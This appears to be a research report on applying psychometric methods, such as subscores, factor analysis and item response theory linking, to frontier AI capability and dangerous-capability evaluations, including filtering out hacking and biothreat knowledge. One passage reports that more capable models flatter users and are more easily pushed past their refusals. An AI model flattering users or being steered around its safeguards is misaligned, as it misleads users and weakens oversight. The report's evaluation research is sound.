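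Sinharay and colleagues also showed that subscores based on too few questions can be unreliable. They divided the mathematics and science questions into three shorter exams of similar difficulty, each with 10 questions per subject. Of the 6,035 people who scored in roughly the bottom quarter for science on one exam, 34% and 49% scored above that level on the other two. A teacher who used the first exam to choose students for extra science lessons would have picked many of the wrong people.

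Experts can also see distinctions that a test can't measure. A committee identified seven areas of skill for iSkills, a test of computer and information literacy, but factor analysis of the results found only one factor. The test now reports a single score. Lists of dangerous capabilities rely on similar expert judgement, so a developer should check that separate scores contain different information before publishing them.

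### Using the test on AI models

Splitting the 20-task cyber category from the earlier example would leave 10 tasks in each new category, about half the number Sinharay recommends based on simulations. A developer can run a model many times on the same 10 tasks, which isn't practical with exam candidates. Repeated runs would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but not the effect of which 10 tasks were chosen.

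There are also far fewer AI models than exam candidates. Haberman's rule requires estimates of reliability and correlation, which would be imprecise if they came from a few dozen models, many of them closely related. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that the original method does not account for this sampling error. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, offers statistical tests that account for it, which would help a developer avoid splitting or merging a category because of chance.

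A more basic problem is that the rule minimises the average error over everyone who takes a test. Sinharay and colleagues describe a candidate who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, far below the average of 19.4, but had a total close to average. Her true mathematics score would be estimated at 18.3 from the total alone and 13.1 from the mathematics questions alone. Even when a total works well for most people, it is least accurate for those with unusual profiles. These cases matter most for AI safety, because a model with mediocre overall scores and exceptional skill in virology could be dangerous.

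Developers therefore shouldn't stop testing a narrow capability just because its subscore fails Haberman's test. They could report a combined estimate that gives some weight to both the subscore and the total, which comes to 14.4 for the candidate above. In the teachers' exam, the combined estimate was more accurate than either score alone in all four subjects, and accuracy for science rose to 0.83. Sinharay and colleagues admit that such estimates are hard to explain to the public, who may dislike a reading score that depends partly on writing. A developer would also have to publish the raw subscore, since combining the scores could pull a dangerously high one below a threshold.

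### Stable upper levels, flexible lower ones

A hierarchy of abilities, like the SOC and O*NET, lets a reviser change the narrow categories while continuing to report the broad ones. Analyses of two successive editions of the Woodcock-Johnson tests show how this can work. Carroll analysed 29 tests from the earlier edition and found a weak factor for language that he thought needed more research. He and McGrew then analysed 46 tests from the next edition, which included more spelling, reading and writing. This second analysis, which McGrew completed in 2022, produced a clear factor for reading and writing. The general factor and eight broad abilities were similar in both analyses, so researchers could revise the uncertain part without starting again.

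The same work shows why new distinctions should be provisional at first. The larger analysis seemed to split processing speed into two factors, one for simple mental tasks and one for schoolwork. When McGrew tried other statistical models on the same data, the two factors were negatively correlated. He considered this untenable and merged them again. A test publisher that had already built separate scores around the two factors would have had to withdraw those scores.

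A broad score is also easier to keep comparable over time. When a new version of an exam repeats some old questions, those questions may be enough to link the total scores but too few to link each subscore. Developers could therefore use broad categories to track long-term trends and narrow ones for diagnosis.

The middle level of a hierarchy may be better to keep stable than the top. Carroll and Horn disagreed for years about whether general intelligence was a real ability, but they largely agreed on the broad abilities beneath it. Kyllonen recommends this middle level for evaluating AI and robots. It would suit dangerous capabilities too, because a single score for overall danger wouldn't show which safeguards a model needed, and dozens of narrow scores would be hard to measure and maintain.

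But broad categories don't automatically stay stable. When McGrew and colleagues added three measures involving mathematics to their network of 20 measures, the three measures of working memory no longer formed a connected group. Splitting a category leaves the SOC's broad totals unchanged, but a broad ability score depends on which tasks it includes. Suppose a model passes 13 of the 20 cyber tasks, or 65%, and the developer then adds a narrow category for staying hidden, with 10 new tasks. If the model passes 2 of them, its overall cyber score falls to 15 out of 30, or 50%, even though its abilities haven't changed. To keep broad scores comparable over time, the developer would have to keep reporting the score for the original 20 tasks alongside the new one.

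## Whether AI capabilities rise and fall together

The abilities of AI models may not divide in the same way as those of people. To find out, researchers mainly either compare many models to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on others, or change how a model is trained to see which of its abilities change. In most comparisons, one general dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. In the training experiments, researchers have found that developers can still weaken one dangerous capability without obvious losses elsewhere.

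### Comparisons of many models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), explained 82% of the variation in scores. Training seemed to affect these factors differently, since models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

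The statistical fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with only 29 models. The models were also closely related. Seventeen came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and many were different sizes or versions of the same model. A second statistical method produced much the same three factors, but from the same 29 models.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, partly by looking for similar names, which left 591. Across 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% typically in human samples. Some of this difference probably comes from the tests, which were longer than most human ones and covered a narrower range of abilities.

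Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities from the CHC framework below the general factor: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Their four-ability model did not work, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. They could not have found a separate cyber factor, because they combined questions on computer security into one score with marketing, global facts and miscellaneous knowledge.

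In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied a related method, principal component analysis, to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The method finds the weighted average of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second average that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first of these components captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

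Ruan and colleagues also used the components to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, based on weaker models' results on simpler benchmarks. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction, so a single general score would have left out useful information.

The 2023 study with three factors seems to contradict the others, but much of the difference comes from the method. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component must capture at least this share of the variation:

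(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

This gives (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 = 58% for Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks, so their data also contain a strong general dimension. For Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, it gives (1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12 = 75%, although their factor analysis put the general factor at 66%. Percentages from the two methods therefore can't be compared directly.

### How much of the pattern comes from time and size

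More recent work has found the same pattern in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, in which a single factor explained 75% of the variation in their scores.

AI capabilities might rise together even if they had little to do with each other, because models tend to get better at everything from one year to the next as developers use more computing power and better methods. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages because both increase as children grow up.

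In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested how much of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from models' release dates. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, it still captured 77%, so release dates explain only a small part of this correlation.

Model size could explain more of the correlation, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor analysis and the method of Ruan and colleagues both wrongly treat a model's scale as a capability. It proposes a statistical model in which scale affects capabilities but is not one of them, and finds that this describes and predicts benchmark results better. If two capabilities correlate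 mainly because of scale, the correlation could weaken once developers train more small, specialised models.

Krakauer also argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. He found that the first component captured 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models from the next six months, and 64% among models from the period after that, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the last figure comes from only four models, which can produce at most three components. The largest must therefore capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated, and it will typically capture more than half. This makes the 64% figure very weak evidence of any particular structure, and Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

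After he removed the general component from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general component had hidden, but it has a mathematical explanation. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so once it is removed, a model that is above its general level on some of them has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25.

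Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and coding with simpler mathematical word problems (0.53). These pairs also had the two highest correlations after the time trends were removed. This is some evidence for two narrower groups of abilities, though it comes from only 19 models.

The table compares the main results.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share explained by the largest dimension |
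|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33% (82% for all three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% (77% without the time trend) |

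A strong general dimension doesn't rule out useful narrower ones. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides the broad factors of earlier studies into finer skills, for example by separating long-document comprehension from general language understanding. It also notes that the earlier studies did not systematically test whether their factors persisted when the tasks or models changed. A developer would need to know whether they do before basing its categories on them.

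### Scores based on what each task demands

Factor analysis describes models relative to one another, so the factors can change when researchers add new models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by rating the questions instead. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people believe or want. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, after checking on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

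They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model would get less than 40% right, but its ability would still be 4.3.

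This would help a developer that revises a category, because adding harder tasks would not by itself make a model look less capable. The developer could also rate old and new tasks on the same scales to see whether the "cyber" category now requires different abilities under the same name.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding people's minds. So although most abilities improve together over time, a particular change in training can improve some much more than others.

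The method would need changes before developers could use it to assess dangerous capabilities. A scale for the natural sciences doesn't distinguish virology from astronomy. A 50% chance of success may also be the wrong standard for a dangerous task, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success in twenty. Most of the 18 scales correlate only weakly or moderately, but these correlations are between the demands of questions, so they don't show whether models with one ability also tend to have another.

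According to Krakauer, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence in 2025 that uses the CHC framework, which comes from research on people, and requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A list of human abilities can reveal gaps that an average score would hide. But scoring AI models on CHC's categories doesn't show that the models' abilities divide in the same way, and the failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model suggests that they may not.

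### Tests of safety and dangerous knowledge

Nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of the dangerous capability tests that developers use in their frameworks. The closest evidence is in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score.

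About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A test of whether models know everyday ethical norms correlated with it at 0.82, and a test of whether they repeat common misconceptions correlated at 0.81. A developer could improve its safety scores on such tests just by training a larger model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But more capable models did worse on some tests of behaviour. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and somewhat more vulnerable to attempts to get round their refusals. This supports treating capability and propensity separately.

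The results for dangerous knowledge are more relevant to the categories in developers' frameworks. Ren and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects that are related to dangerous knowledge but not harmful in themselves. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its general capability was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity.

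These figures also limit how separate the subjects can be from each other. If two scores have correlations of a and b with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between

ab − √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) and ab + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

For biology (0.875 before rounding) and cybersecurity (0.86), this gives a range from about 0.51 to 1.00. If the two subjects had nothing in common except general capability, the correlation would be 0.875 × 0.86 = 0.75. Among these models, then, a model's knowledge of biology would be a fair guide to its knowledge of cybersecurity.

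That result may not extend to harder tests of practical skill, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack. Part of the correlation may also come from skill at multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question gives 46% accuracy, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

How a test is scored can also affect whether it seems to measure something separate. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same questions, one measure correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and the other at 0.20. Developers should therefore try more than one scoring method before concluding that two categories are redundant.

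*FUSE* provides more direct evidence on chemical and biological tests. About 92% of its 3,773 knowledge questions cover general science that someone would need before learning anything specific to weapons. Models scored up to 16.8 percentage points lower on a more specialised subset of 138 questions than on the full set. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had the largest drop, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 also had one of 14.8 points. A high score on general science can therefore overstate what a model knows about the most relevant subjects.

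This is a good reason to report the specialised questions separately, but it doesn't show that they measure a separate ability. They may just be harder. If every model scored about 15 points lower on them, the two scores would still rise and fall together. To show a separate ability, researchers would need to find models that did much better on one set of questions than their score on the other would predict.

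### Removing one kind of knowledge

Researchers can train such models deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained some on the full set of documents and others on the same set with documents related to biological threats removed.

Their filter worked in two stages. The first kept any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the first had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models were trained on the same total amount of text as the others.

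The team tested biological knowledge with a version of the WMDP questions that doesn't let a model compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance but showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The knowledge was also hard to put back, even with further training on about 300 million tokens (small pieces of text) of relevant material.

This is strong evidence that developers can separate one area of knowledge from the rest, because the team changed the training data and kept the model's design the same. But the filtered models could still use such knowledge, and they did well when the team gave them a passage that contained the answer. A developer that tests a filtered model without a search tool could therefore greatly overestimate how safe it will be once users connect it to the internet.

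The experiment has two other important limits. The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so there was not much knowledge to remove. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. The tests also covered only knowledge, not practical work such as helping a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure.

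### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar approach with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do in cyberattacks, so it removed related material from both the model's training text and its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

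*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 4.3 |
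| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but its coding ability remained strong. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's Astra (58.2%). Moonshot could therefore reduce the model's hacking ability without badly damaging its general coding ability, so the two are partly separable.

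But the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts removed only 9.5 points, or 17%, of that gain. This slightly understates their effect, because a score already close to 100% has little room to rise. If the improvement is measured in log-odds, which give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, the cuts removed 27% of it.

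The most likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding bugs and trying again when something fails. Moonshot could remove examples of attacks, but not these skills without making the model worse at programming, its main use. These shared skills are the strong general component that appeared in the earlier comparisons between models.

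Another possible explanation is that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which builds on Kimi K3, kept some of the earlier model's hacking knowledge, unless Moonshot retrained it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models from scratch. The published results also don't include a coding score for the version without the cuts, so nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether coding ability suffered slightly. The results show that the two abilities are partly separable, but they don't give a reliable figure for how much of hacking ability is general.

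The two experiments suggest that specific knowledge is easier to separate from general capability than practical skill is. They also show that the correlations between capabilities depend partly on developers' choices. If some developers filter out biology and others filter out hacking, capabilities in these two areas will correlate less in future models than in the models Ren and colleagues studied. That is one concrete reason for Carroll's caution about treating correlated skills as one.

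### When the tests or the models change

Saturation can make capabilities look more separate than they are, because the small differences that remain between models' scores are largely due to luck or faulty questions. Even without saturation, a correlation usually falls when researchers compare models that are more alike. If two scores have a correlation of r among all models, and researchers then choose a group in which one score varies only u times as much, the expected correlation in that group is

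ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If two tests have a correlation of 0.90, and the scores on one of them are only 40% as spread out in a narrower group of models, the correlation in that group falls to 0.36 / √(0.19 + 0.13) = 0.64, even though the relationship between the abilities is unchanged. This could explain some of the decline that Krakauer found, since models from the same few months tend to be more alike than models from several years. Researchers could check by giving harder tests to a group that includes weaker models as well as the newest ones.

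A test may also measure different things in different models, which is a harder problem. In psychology, a test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores may not mean equal ability.

*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI models human tests, explains why invariance can fail even between two language models. Developers tune their models on different data, so one with extra training in law may average higher on a broad exam than another model despite being much worse at chemistry. The same could happen with two generations of one developer's models. For instance, Astra passed an ExploitBench task by recalling a different flaw, so its result measured memory. An older model that worked out the intended attack would have earned the same pass through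 skill.

Research on personality tests offers another reason to be careful about applying human categories to AI models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers did not show the five-part structure that psychologists find in people. Yet the questionnaire could still do well on a common check of whether its questions measure the same thing. This shows that a test can look reliable when given to AI models without measuring what it measures in people, although a finding about personality tests doesn't show that ability tests fail in the same way.

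Developers could check for this problem by comparing old and new models with similar total scores task by task. If the newer models did much better on some tasks and much worse on others, the total would no longer be a fair way to compare the two generations, and a correlation calculated across both could be misleading. The check requires enough old and new models with similar scores, which may be hard to find when each generation is much better than the last.

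Finally, a correlation ignores how high the scores are, while a threshold depends on exactly that. Suppose that three successive models have these invented scores:

| Model | Finding flaws | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 5% |
| Second | 50% | 15% |
| Third | 70% | 25% |

The three models score 30%, 50% and 70% at finding flaws and 5%, 15% and 25% at avoiding detection, so the correlation between the two abilities is 1. But if the threshold for each is 50%, the second model reaches it for finding flaws, while even the third is only halfway there for avoiding detection. Averaging the third model's scores into a single 47.5% would hide this difference.

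## Linking scores when the tests change

Once models pass nearly every task in a test, developers have to write harder tasks, and scoring 60% on the new test may take more ability than scoring 80% on the old one. Comparability ratios can't correct for this, because they convert counts of cases rather than scores. Exam boards have the same problem whenever they replace old questions, and they solve it by linking, which places scores from different tests on one scale.

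### Item response theory

A percentage score depends on both the test-taker and the questions. Item response theory separates the two by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, measured on the same scale. In its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic formula, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the record of who answered what correctly.

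Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1. It would score 73% on a test whose questions all have a difficulty of 0, and 27% on one whose questions all have a difficulty of 2. Although the scores differ, both tests should give about the same estimate of the model's ability.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. The zero point is arbitrary, so analysts often set it at the average ability of whoever took the test. If one group of models takes the old test and a newer group takes the new one, the two scales will have different zeros.

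### Anchor items

Testers can find the distance between the two tests' zero points by keeping some questions, called anchor items, in both tests. The figures below are invented and tidier than real ones would be.

| Anchor item | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
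| E | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The questions seem easier on the new scale only because the newer models, whose average sets its zero, are better. The shift is

0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7

and testers add it to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. A new model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.2 on the old one. An extra 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of success on any question, since e^0.7 is about 2.

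Anchors can link scores only if they are as hard as they were before for a test-taker of the same ability, which is a form of measurement invariance. Keeping their wording the same does not guarantee this.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Staff at the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme that tests samples of schoolchildren, learned this from its 1986 reading test. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes what seemed to be a substantial fall in the performance of 9- and 17-year-olds, alongside a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. It was apparently the first abnormal result in the programme's 18 years, and it delayed publication by at least four months, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). The pattern was suspicious because it is hard to think of anything that could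 have harmed the reading of the youngest and oldest students within two years, but not of those in between.

Officials published the 1986 results without comparing them to earlier years. They also agreed to test students in 1988 to find out whether the fall in scores was real (Education Week, 1990). *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presented the findings. Zwick (1992) wrote that changes in the order and context of the questions had partly caused the fall.

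A small effect of this kind is enough to distort a trend. Suppose a new layout makes every anchor harder by 0.2, perhaps because students reach the questions later, when they are tired. If analysts assume that the difficulties haven't changed, they will underestimate every student's ability by 0.2. A student who used to have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly now has a 45% chance, and seems to have become a worse reader.

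Testers can detect such an effect by giving the old version to one random group and the new version to another in the same year. The groups should have the same average ability, so a large difference between their scores must come from the versions. AI developers can do this more easily, because the same model can take both versions without remembering the first.

The anomaly also damaged confidence in the test. One critic told Education Week (1988) that an assessment does little good if people look for other explanations whenever it shows something surprising. A developer would have the same difficulty if its models' cyber scores jumped at the same time as it changed the test environment.

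### A frozen test beside a modern one

After the anomaly, NAEP became much more cautious about making seemingly minor changes. But a test that never changes gradually stops matching what schools teach, so NAEP runs two assessments. The main assessment changes with the curriculum, while the long-term trend assessment keeps its content and procedures as constant as possible and has reading results going back to the early 1970s.

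People can mistake one series for the other. Mother Jones' *Is Our Kids Learning, Revisited* describes two commentators who disagreed about how much American children's reading had improved. One used long-term results for younger children since the mid-1970s and the other used main results for 8th graders since 2002, so both could have been right about their own series.

Keeping a test the same doesn't keep the group of test-takers the same. *Partitioning NAEP Trend Data* (Beaton and Chromy, 2007) recalculates average scores as if the racial and ethnic mix of students had not changed since 1975. In AI, the average score of all models released in a year could fall just because companies released more small ones. Comparing only the best models of each year avoids this problem.

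AI developers could also run a frozen test beside a modern one, but the frozen test would not last for decades. They would have to introduce each new test while the old one could still distinguish between at least some models, and give both tests to the same models during the overlap.

### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Different AI benchmarks seldom have questions in common, but many models take several benchmarks, so the models can provide the link instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

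score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and the older one has a difficulty of 0. A model scores 88% on the older benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the newer one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. A second model scores 73% on the newer benchmark, so its capability is 4. The second model is 2 units more capable than the first, although it was never tested on the older benchmark.

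Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these add little to the links. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

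The research group Epoch AI publishes and updates an index based on this method, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change to the calculation that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. This assumption worked fairly well for most benchmarks, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. An index like this therefore can't replace separate scores for cyber or biology.

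The index also depends on how researchers divide the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight. If a developer split its "cyber" test in two, the index could therefore change even if every model's answers stayed the same. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but only totals are published for many benchmarks.

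An index like this could supply the common scale that Anthropic's AI research threshold needs. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where it could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when there was none. On real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. The index can't show whether automation caused such a change.

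### METR's revised time horizons

METR uses human working time to link its tests. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR estimates it with

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where h is the model's time horizon, t is the human time for the task and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a version of item response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. In principle, METR can put a new task on the scale by timing people on it, without any anchor items.

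In January, METR (2026) tested how well this works. It enlarged its set of software tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised 53 of the existing tasks. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows half of them.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
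| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When the tasks changed, the oldest models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so no single correction can convert the old figures into the new ones. A perfect link would have left the horizons about the same, and a change in scale alone would have changed them all by the same factor. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

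The new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, which are very wide. GPT-5's old horizon, for example, could have been anywhere from 68 to 281 minutes. But METR notes that those margins allow for an entirely different set of tasks, while the old and new sets overlap a lot, so falling within the margins is only weak evidence that the changes are due to luck. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in return for a better test.

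METR had also changed the software that runs its tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks under both the old and new software. For o3, the new software alone lowered the horizon on these tasks from 94 to 78 minutes. On the new tasks, however, o3 scored 116 minutes under the old software and 119 under the new. Some of the drop on the old tasks may therefore be chance, and METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall changes. If METR had run only the new tasks on the new software, it could not have separated the effect of the tasks from that of the software.

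METR has revised its figures several times since then. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% without any new test results. In May, it added a warning to its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The latest version appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR added much longer tasks and found that recent models, including Astra, could complete work that takes a person about a week. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimated rather than measured, and the link between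 old and new scores depends on those times.

### How reliable is human time as a scale?

Timing people is expensive, especially on long tasks. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In its March analysis, METR found that 80% of estimated times were within a factor of four of the true value, so a task estimated at 8 hours could easily take anywhere from 2 to 32.

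Errors in human times distort the horizons more than the trend. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This reanalysis could not check whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make the doubling time less reliable.

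Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans may not represent equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it harder to establish that progress has sped up, because models may have moved quickly through an easy part of the scale.

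### What breaks a link

If anchor questions leak into a model's training data, the model can recall the answers, and the anchors seem easier than they are. Suppose item E in the earlier example leaks, and its difficulty on the new scale comes out as −1.4 instead of 0.6. The anchors' average difficulty on the new scale falls to −0.7 and the shift becomes 1.1, which overstates the ability of every new model by 0.4, including those that never saw the leaked question. Testers could spot the leak, because E has shifted by 2.7 and the other anchors by 0.7. If they remove E, the shift returns to 0.7. But if all five anchors had leaked to the same extent, none would stand out.

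METR checked for leaks by recalculating horizons without its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. Nearly all the difference came from a few tasks on optimising AI research code, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon, and the evidence fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a leak.

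Anchors also stop working when models saturate them. A success rate of 99% means a model's ability is 4.6 units above the question's difficulty, and 99.9% means 6.9. In 1,000 attempts, these rates are 10 failures and 1 failure, so a few chance failures can move the link by more than two units. If a model never fails, the formula can't give a finite difference.

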